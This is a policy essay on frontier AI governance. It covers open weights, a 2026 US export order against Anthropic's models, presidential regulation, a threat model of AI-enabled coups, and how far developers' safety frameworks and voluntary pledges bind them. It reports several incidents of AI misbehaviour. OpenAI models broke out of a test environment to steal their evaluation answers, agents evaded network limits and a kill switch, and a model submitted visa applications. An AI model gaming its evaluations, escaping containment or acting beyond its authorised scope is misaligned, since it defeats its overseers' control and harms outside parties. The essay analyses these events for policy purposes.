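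Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that the market has a serious problem. They argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* that a little market power in AI might be good and that the industry is highly innovative despite having only a few players. Their argument is a better response to complaints about slow progress than to complaints about control, because a few companies can innovate very quickly and still make decisions for everyone else.

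### Keeping open weights available

Many small companies build their products by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it, which costs far less than training one. A ban on open-weight models could put those companies out of business even if they were exempt from regulatory paperwork.

The fullest industry statement against restrictions is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it to oppose a potential ban. The signatories argue that open weights let companies and public institutions build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve safety, because if a few closed models run everything, a flaw in one becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders can't easily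 examine the model to find it. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), counted 235 signatory companies by early August. They include Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, so the owners or operators of four of the five leading developers signed. This counts against the view that the large developers all want to shut open models out. But some signatories have obvious reasons to support open weights, since Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing power whichever model a customer runs. Signing a letter also requires little of a company. Dickinson notes that in March 2025 OpenAI had recommended a ban on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

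Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but Amodei called for action against "industrial-scale distillation operations". The signatories regard distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as an ordinary technique, and want targeted laws only against unlawful copying. The dispute matters for competition because distillation lets a newcomer learn cheaply from the leaders. A broad restriction would protect the leaders' investment without banning any model, while a narrow one might stop large-scale extraction through fake accounts but still let a university compare its model's answers with Claude's.

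Open models already put pressure on prices. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla signed the July letter, so it has a view on the subject, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. If the figure is about right, a developer that charges a premium for the best model has only four months before customers can get something similar for less. If each open release had to wait four more months for approval while the closed model was already on sale, the leader's advantage would last about eight months.

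### Why released weights are different

People who worry about misuse may find the same figure alarming. If a closed model can break into hospital networks, then within half a year anyone may be able to download a model that can do the same. Microsoft and the other signatories concede that the original developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

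The safeguards in a downloaded model are also easy to remove. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, described "abliterated" models to Tom's Hardware. These are copies from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts many of them. The process adds no new abilities, but it makes the existing ones available to everyone. Flick was not persuaded that the benefit to security researchers makes up for this wider access. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but that would not delete the copies on private computers.

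This is a strong reason to test an open model before release, because a mistake can't be undone afterward, and to hold back one that gives serious help with mass killing. But it is a poor reason to restrict models that are well behind the frontier and whose abilities are already widely available. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their additional risks, but warned that this could change with the next generation. Mythos has since shown a skill at finding security flaws that makes his warning look well founded.

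Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting downloadable models may fail even as a safety measure. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloadable ones are among their main routes to advanced AI. If governments close that route without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to informal copies and to suppliers in places with less supervision. Regulators would then see less of what happens. He adds that the safeguards of closed models can also be removed, citing a 2024 experiment in which Qi and others did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, through the company's own customization service, for less than $0.20.

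His comparison leaves out that OpenAI can close a loophole in its service or cut off a customer, while the publisher of a downloaded model can do neither. His evidence that people evade restrictions is indirect. It includes a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that office bans are hard to enforce, but it is weak evidence of whether a small criminal group could obtain a strong model that its developer had never released.

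Gomes would keep open weights and put the controls in hardware, using chips that could verify what runs on them and limit unapproved computing. He also wants an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Older chips lack such controls, so the scheme would take years to become effective. It would also give chip makers, and whoever approved the computing, some control over models that people run privately. Nvidia and a few governments might then gain the power that open weights had taken from OpenAI.

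### When the developer chooses who gets the strongest model

Developers also restrict access to their own models even without a general ban. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The safety case for this is good, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders may need months to repair theirs. A head start for defenders could protect a hospital or a bank from an attack.

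But somebody has to choose which defenders to admit. If OpenAI admits a large security company and rejects a start-up that competes with it, the large company gains a better product and the start-up cannot appeal. OpenAI might also hesitate to admit a firm that is building a rival model. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an outside body to hear complaints would make it harder to choose unfairly. The government could also require OpenAI to reserve places for public hospitals and small firms that would bring it little business.

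A ban on releasing a model could lengthen the developer's lead if it still allows internal use. OpenAI, for example, could withhold a model from customers but use it to write software and design the next model while competitors wait for access. This objection applies much less to Amodei's November proposal, which would let authorities block internal use as well.

### Which rules would shield incumbents

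Requiring every developer to get a licence, with a large fixed cost and no deadline for approval, would shield incumbents most directly. So would a general ban on open weights or a standard that copied one company's methods. A low, fixed computing threshold would at first cover the leaders and gradually reach their small competitors.

Duties that apply only to companies with very large revenue or research spending would protect incumbents much less, though they could discourage a company near the threshold from growing. Free public testing would help small developers more than large ones. Permanent examiners inside the largest companies, as ARI proposes, would burden only those companies. The table applies the five questions to the main options.

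| Option | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every developer | Licensing authority | Licensing authority | The authority | No change | Harder, above all for small companies |
| Disclosure above $500 million in revenue | Legislature | The developer | Officials and the public | No change | Small companies exempt; relatively heavy just above the line |
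| General ban on open weights | Government | Government, for open releases | Fewer outside researchers | Developers keep exclusive control of weights | Harder for companies that adapt existing models |
| Restricted access that the developer controls | The developer | The developer | The developer and approved users | No change | Approved companies gain an advantage |
| Dickinson's reliance on general law | Courts, usually after harm | The developer | Mostly the parties to lawsuits | No change | No licence, but a risk of expensive lawsuits |
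| Von Thun's public rules with competition enforcement | Legislature and regulators | The developer, within public rules | Regulators | No change unless authorities order a sale | Easier, if customers can switch |

A rule's purpose doesn't tell us which group it belongs to. An honest safety advocate could draft the universal licence, and a developer that wanted only to hurt its rivals might support free public testing because it sounded responsible. Legislators could learn more by asking a company with $600 million in revenue what the draft would cost it, since that company is over the revenue threshold but cannot yet spread the expense as Google can.

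## The case that oversight gives governments too much power

Any rule strong enough to stop OpenAI gives some official the power to stop it, possibly for reasons other than safety. A president could hold up a model because its maker had criticised him, or because a donor sold a competing one. Civil-liberties and free-market writers therefore ask who will check the government once it can overrule the companies. Their examples were mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when an order from the Trump administration led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide for 18 days.

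### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary scheme. Developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). The National Security Agency would use a secret benchmark to decide which models counted as frontier, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

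A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations only. According to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, exposing the model's full ability to find and exploit security flaws. Reports identified the company as Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* dates a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to Thursday 11 June.

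The next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull back a "jailbroken" model, one whose safeguards users could bypass, and that the government had imposed export controls within two hours (*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026)). The government published no test results with its order, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

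On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had received no comparable order. But officials had decided that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions, and OpenAI delayed the full release and split it into restricted tiers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

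Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart note that informal negotiations ended both companies' restrictions within weeks. Such negotiations produce no ruling that the next developer can consult.

### Legal authority, reasons and appeals

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China but had never sent one this broad.

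Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that could help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see why the second should stop a Canadian accountant from using Claude. The department was also using both in a new way. It had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was even considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

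At first the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, gave a partial explanation to a House committee in July. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". No other department had to approve it, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments.

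Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Commerce's rules generally let a company ask the under secretary to reconsider a decision, but here that meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his boss. The 2018 act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue agencies. A challenger therefore has to make a narrower argument, for example that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made this argument in court. When the government withdrew the order, it presumably left the court with much less to decide.

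The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, built a broader case on this episode in October 2026. It argues that the executive can declare a model dangerous without fixed criteria, published reasons or an appeal. Even agreements that are voluntary in name, it says, may be "jawboning", in which officials use threats to get what they could not order. Cato's main worry is free speech. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has said it may treat ideological bias in an AI system as a deceptive practice, and a president could punish a company for a "woke" chatbot while claiming to act for security reasons.

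Cato overstates the legal point, since Lutnick's letter did cite a statute and a customer did sue. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court also held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech. But a company has to prove coercion to use that ruling, and it may not want to sue officials who will soon examine its next model. Cato is right that Google could not tell from the June order when the same thing might happen to Gemini.

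### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes a trend that began long before June. The title refers to economic rules that a president imposes directly, bypassing both Congress and the agencies. Biden did this to AI developers, and Trump did it to telecommunications companies in his first term. The president relies on powers that the Constitution or Congress gives him personally, often in very broad terms. Courts review these rules less strictly than they review agency rules. The president can also skip procedures that agencies must follow, including publishing a draft rule and considering comments, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell explains.

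Meyer and Sitaraman expect presidential regulation to grow, for four reasons. Congress is gridlocked, and lawyers on both the left and the right have developed expansive theories of presidential power. The Supreme Court has made it harder for ambitious agency rules to survive. Judges also defer to presidents on foreign affairs, which are hard to separate from domestic ones. This deference matters a great deal for AI because almost every popular chatbot has foreign users, so an administration can treat almost any dispute about a chatbot's safeguards as a matter of exports.

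Many free-market writers welcomed the Supreme Court's rulings against agencies. This is awkward for them, because a president has more reason to act alone if an agency cannot make a lasting rule after a year of hearings.

The June order was presidential regulation only in a loose sense, because a cabinet secretary signed it under his department's powers. But it had the faults that Meyer and Sitaraman find in presidential regulation, which they consider less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The Commerce Department imposed the order on a Friday evening, narrowed it two weeks later and dropped it four days after that.

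### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created a permanent staff for his AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the new body will coordinate federal policy and report to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Michael, FTC head Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

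Formally, the force mainly gives advice. Its reported charter calls for a report within 120 days on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and the cost of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report should reach Trump in February 2027. The charter also suggests examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

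Without waiting for that study, the force began by telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026)). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026)). Yet neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing centre has a mandate to require such reports (*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026)).

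A company would still be unwise to ignore the instruction. Michael, who is responsible for the force's relations with developers, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and that the Justice Department could act too. In November that department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and be its main contact with the White House body, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Ferguson's FTC is reportedly already investigating OpenAI. A developer that refused to report an incident might break no federal reporting law and still be investigated by people who were at the meeting.

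BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that Michael also opposes regulating AI before release and hopes the government will not take stakes in the companies. So an official can reject regulation on free-market grounds and still want wide discretion over individual companies. That discretion may be worse for the companies than regulation, because they can read a regulation in advance.

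### How AI could help a small group take power

The worry so far has been about officials misusing ordinary powers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines a much worse danger, the use of AI to stage a coup.

1. Anyone who seizes or keeps power illegally needs many other people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within three days.
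2. Advanced AI could do more and more of the work of analysts, administrators, hackers and eventually soldiers. A leader would then need far fewer willing people.
3. These systems might obey one person instead of the law. A head of state could openly demand such loyalty, or a developer could secretly train it into a model that the army later adopts.
4. A few people might have exclusive access to systems much better at strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks than anything their opponents could use.
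5. A small group with these advantages could take power by force, or an elected leader could gradually remove the checks on his office.

Some kinds of oversight would make the fourth step easier. Under the June executive order, for instance, officials may see a model a month before the public does and help decide who else gets early access. A single national AI project would concentrate access even more.

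But Davidson and colleagues also fear coups by company executives, and several of their remedies are forms of oversight. They want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, developers to disclose what their systems can do, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems. They argue against leaving either a president or a chief executive in sole control.

The argument remains a forecast, since no government can replace its army with today's models. A plotter would also have to trust AI that does not always do what its makers want. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company to steal the answers to their own evaluation. A milder version of the argument seems more plausible in the near term. Reading a million citizens' messages used to take thousands of clerks, any of whom could leak to a newspaper, but a small staff could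 do it with an AI system.

### From informal pressure to nationalisation

A government can gain control of frontier AI without buying shares in the companies that develop it. The table lists the main steps, from least to most intrusive.

| Step | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request, as with GPT-5.6 | Officials, in private | The company, under pressure | The company and officials | No change | Well-connected companies may fare better |
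| Order to one company, as with Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The company and officials; the public learns little | No change | Newcomers cannot predict an order |
| Licence under a statute | Legislature and regulator | Regulator, subject to the courts | Regulator; the public can read the criteria | No change | Harder if small companies need a licence |
| Government stake or golden share | The company and the government | The board, with government votes or a veto | Officials may learn more as shareholders | The public, in part | Rivals compete with a company the state partly owns |
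| Nationalisation | The government | The government | Officials; secrecy laws may cover the rest | The government | Perhaps nobody without permission |

A form of oversight that gives a government more formal power can be less arbitrary. A licensing authority has more formal power than an official who telephones OpenAI, but it has to apply criteria that OpenAI can read and dispute. The official may get the same result without leaving any record.

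Nationalisation would give the government the profits as well as control over decisions. It would also remove a check on the government, since a private developer can at least refuse a request, complain in public or sue. The laboratory's researchers would work for the state, and officials could classify a worrying test result that a company might have had to disclose.

American law makes nationalisation difficult. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law to take over a developer, but the Constitution would require compensation, which could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A president who mainly wanted control could get much of it more cheaply with licences and export orders.

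### What supporters of oversight reply

If somebody must decide whether to release a model that could disable a power grid, an elected government has a stronger claim to make that decision than any company, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI. Even Michael, who opposes most new regulation, has warned against giving a few AI executives too much power.

This is a good argument for public authority but a weaker one for a private letter from a cabinet secretary. Voters elect Congress too, and when Kessler testified, members of both parties questioned how the export-control bureau works. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing open rules that apply to everyone.

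A more practical reply is that a statute would limit power that officials already use. The lack of a federal law on frontier AI did not stop the administration from acting in June under a statute written for other purposes. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme. Just Security concluded that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to issue only one-off, private directives.

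Anthropic drew a similar conclusion on the day of the order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Cato also wants the law to define the government's role, so it disagrees with groups such as ARI less than it first appears. Cato and ARI both object to leaving penalties to what ARI calls "political whims".

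This reply is incomplete because a new licensing law would not repeal the Export Control Reform Act. Unless Congress said otherwise, an administration that lost a licensing case in court might try again with an export letter. A statute meant to replace improvised powers would have to state when officials may no longer use them.

Opinions about executive power also tend to change with the president. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) observes that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump actually shut them down. A legislator from either party could test a draft law by imagining the other party's least scrupulous politician in charge of it.

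### Comparing the safeguards

Under ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders, the June order would have lapsed on Monday 15 June unless the government had asked a court to extend it. In that case, a judge would have reviewed the government's evidence, which might have been sufficient.

Other proposals limit officials in different ways. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for intermediate steps. With such options, an official might, for example, have made Anthropic restrict Fable 5's work on computer security while ordinary customers kept access to its other capabilities. Mehta proposes publishing an index of how quickly frontier capabilities are growing. Officials could still decide for themselves whether to tighten controls, but they would have to respond to the index publicly.

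*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes banning certain government uses of AI by default and having Congress vote on each exception, roughly as the Senate votes on senior appointments. This would help with the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, which testing rules for private companies barely address.

| Proposal | What would limit officials | What could still go wrong |
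|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties set in law; European courts can review the Commission's decisions | The Commission both investigates and decides |
| ARI's blueprint | Named offices, an evidence standard and a 72-hour limit without an application to a court | Judges may defer to claims about national security |
| Sunstein's commission | Five members share the decision | The president may be able to dismiss them |
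| Mehta's early-warning system | Officials must respond publicly to an index | They keep the final say |
| LawAI's approval votes | Congress approves sensitive government uses | A loyal majority could approve anything |
| Davidson and colleagues | Several bodies have access; outsiders look for hidden loyalties | The bodies may not stay independent |

Safeguards against officials who would misuse this power also slow down officials who would use it well. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. A time limit such as ARI's seems a better compromise, because the government can act the same day but has to justify itself soon afterwards. However, a time limit would not address informal requests. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without any order for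 a court to review, so a law would also have to make officials record and disclose what they ask companies to do.

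## Whether developers' safety commitments constrain them

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to, but it already had its own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Governments need less power over developers if they keep such rules even when doing so is expensive. But if developers can rewrite the rules whenever a competitor gets close, their executives are as free as before to decide what to release, and the rules mainly make the companies look responsible.

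### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a pair of thresholds, one for the risk and one for the safeguards. For cyberattacks, the process runs roughly as follows.

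1. The company picks the dangers it will track and sets a threshold for each. For instance, it might choose the point at which a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.
2. Its staff test the model, sometimes together with outsiders.
3. Somebody judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the executives decide, though a committee of the board can overrule them.
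4. If the model has crossed it, the company adds safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft or filters that block dangerous requests.
5. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company should stop. But most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and many do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.
6. The company can amend the framework. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors.

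In effect, the company chooses its own safety tests, judges the results and can change the standard for passing. Some frameworks also allow exceptions based on competitors' actions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Frameworks can still affect decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

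The record at xAI is worse. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left them out. Written thresholds let outsiders notice such a change, but they did not stop xAI from making it.

### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration also obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on society's greatest challenges. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody was responsible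 for checking whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

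The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. A developer with excellent security might not want to describe it. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models received the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also help to advertise the models.

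Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had constrained a company. OpenAI might have tested its models for the same dangers without making any commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and they suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments. They suggest that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would be much more informative than a list of everything they do.

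### Scoring the frameworks themselves

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, these commitments were much stronger than those made in 2023 because they included a duty to stop.

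Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI examined the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than vague ones. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

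Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments, on public evidence to 2024 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns differ because Wang and colleagues gave a point for reasonable evidence that a company had done something, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how firmly a document commits the company to future action. The second measure bears more directly on whether the document restrains anyone, and on it the leaders are far from binding themselves. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

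The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and developers can fairly object that airlines had decades to learn from crashes. But a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision. Immature science therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores. For most of the missing governance promises, at least one competitor has already made a similar one.

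The study is a limited guide to conduct because it scores written frameworks. A careful company would score badly if its framework were short, and a careless company might score well if its framework were well drafted. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is based on its policy of May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

### One dropped pledge and several pauses

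The February rewrite removed Anthropic's best-known promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises, because Anthropic's framework had scored higher than any other company's, and Anthropic removed its most demanding part before it had ever forced a pause. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise made at Seoul, which contained no exception for a company whose competitors were close behind.

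But developers did hold back in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost.

| Month | Decision | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competitors close behind |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that GPT-6 Astra might cross its highest cyber threshold |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Further escapes by its agents |
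| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic puts off training its next model by more than six weeks | Amodei's calls to slow the frontier |

The August pause comes closest to a framework working as intended. Once a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The pause came almost four weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the framework may have shaped the company's response, but it did not prevent the accident.

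OpenAI's pause in training in September also followed an incident, but reports differ about which one. Press Trust of India described an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* mentions an agent that failed to respond to a "kill switch". OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI decides when the pause ends as well as when it starts.

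Safety was one motive, but OpenAI also had legal and commercial ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, and he followed it with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Business customers would also be unhappy with GPT-6.1 Astra if it logged into systems that they had told it to leave alone.

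In February, Anthropic decided that it could not keep its promise to pause, so Amodei's warning about companies that retreat from their voluntary commitments applies to his own company too. Nine months later, in November, Anthropic held back even though it had given up the pledge. This suggests that executives' current judgement of the danger and of their competitors matters more than what they wrote earlier.

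The pauses still matter, because two weeks without training is a real setback when developers are only months apart. But if a company can start and end a restraint as it likes, the decision stays with the company, even if it decides well.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a two-page promise at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so all five leading developers took part. The table lists the promise's four main clauses, from the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

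| Duty | Who carries it out | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and prevent unintended hacking | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| Check that these controls work, and fix any problems | A team inside the company | The same committee |
| Assess the controls independently | An external auditor or evaluator | The same committee |
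| Oversee the teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find | Independent members of the company's board | Nobody outside the company |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four duties into law "over time".

The accord has more requirements for how companies check themselves than the earlier promises did, and fewer prohibitions. It omits the Seoul duty not to deploy a model that is too dangerous and the public reporting in the 2023 commitments. It requires companies to fix problems but not to stop training while they do, and it sets no deadline or capability threshold. A company could release a dangerous model and still comply fully, provided its controls worked as the company intended.

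An independent board committee is a useful check if the directors can resist the chief executive. Meta's directors may find this difficult because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes and can replace them. External auditors face pressures of their own.

The accord has no sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful. It notes that a public promise might let the Federal Trade Commission punish a company that breaks it, presumably for deceiving the public, which could give the accord some force without a new law.

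To bring a case against Google, a regulator would have to show that the company's controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. The case might also depend on the White House's view of Google at the time, because the commission's head helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

Malhotra and colleagues found that the most reassuring promises are modest ones that a whole industry makes together. The accord between the White House and major AI developers was a promise of this kind, and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But the accord does not seem to have calmed people much, at least outside the White House. Within two months, California's governor had called for state standards, and Amodei, who had signed the accord, had asked for a law that would let an agency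 block AI training.

Even so, governments continue to obtain safety pledges from developers. In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten Dumfries House Principles on "human-centred" AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Responsible Care

The best-known test of promises without sanctions comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt principles and codes of practice on safety and pollution. In the programme's first decade, the association did not expel members for breaking the codes or require outside audits of their compliance.

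In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They compared members' and non-members' plants using the official register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies can take advantage of an industry's promises. A company with a bad record could share the programme's good name without paying for much improvement.

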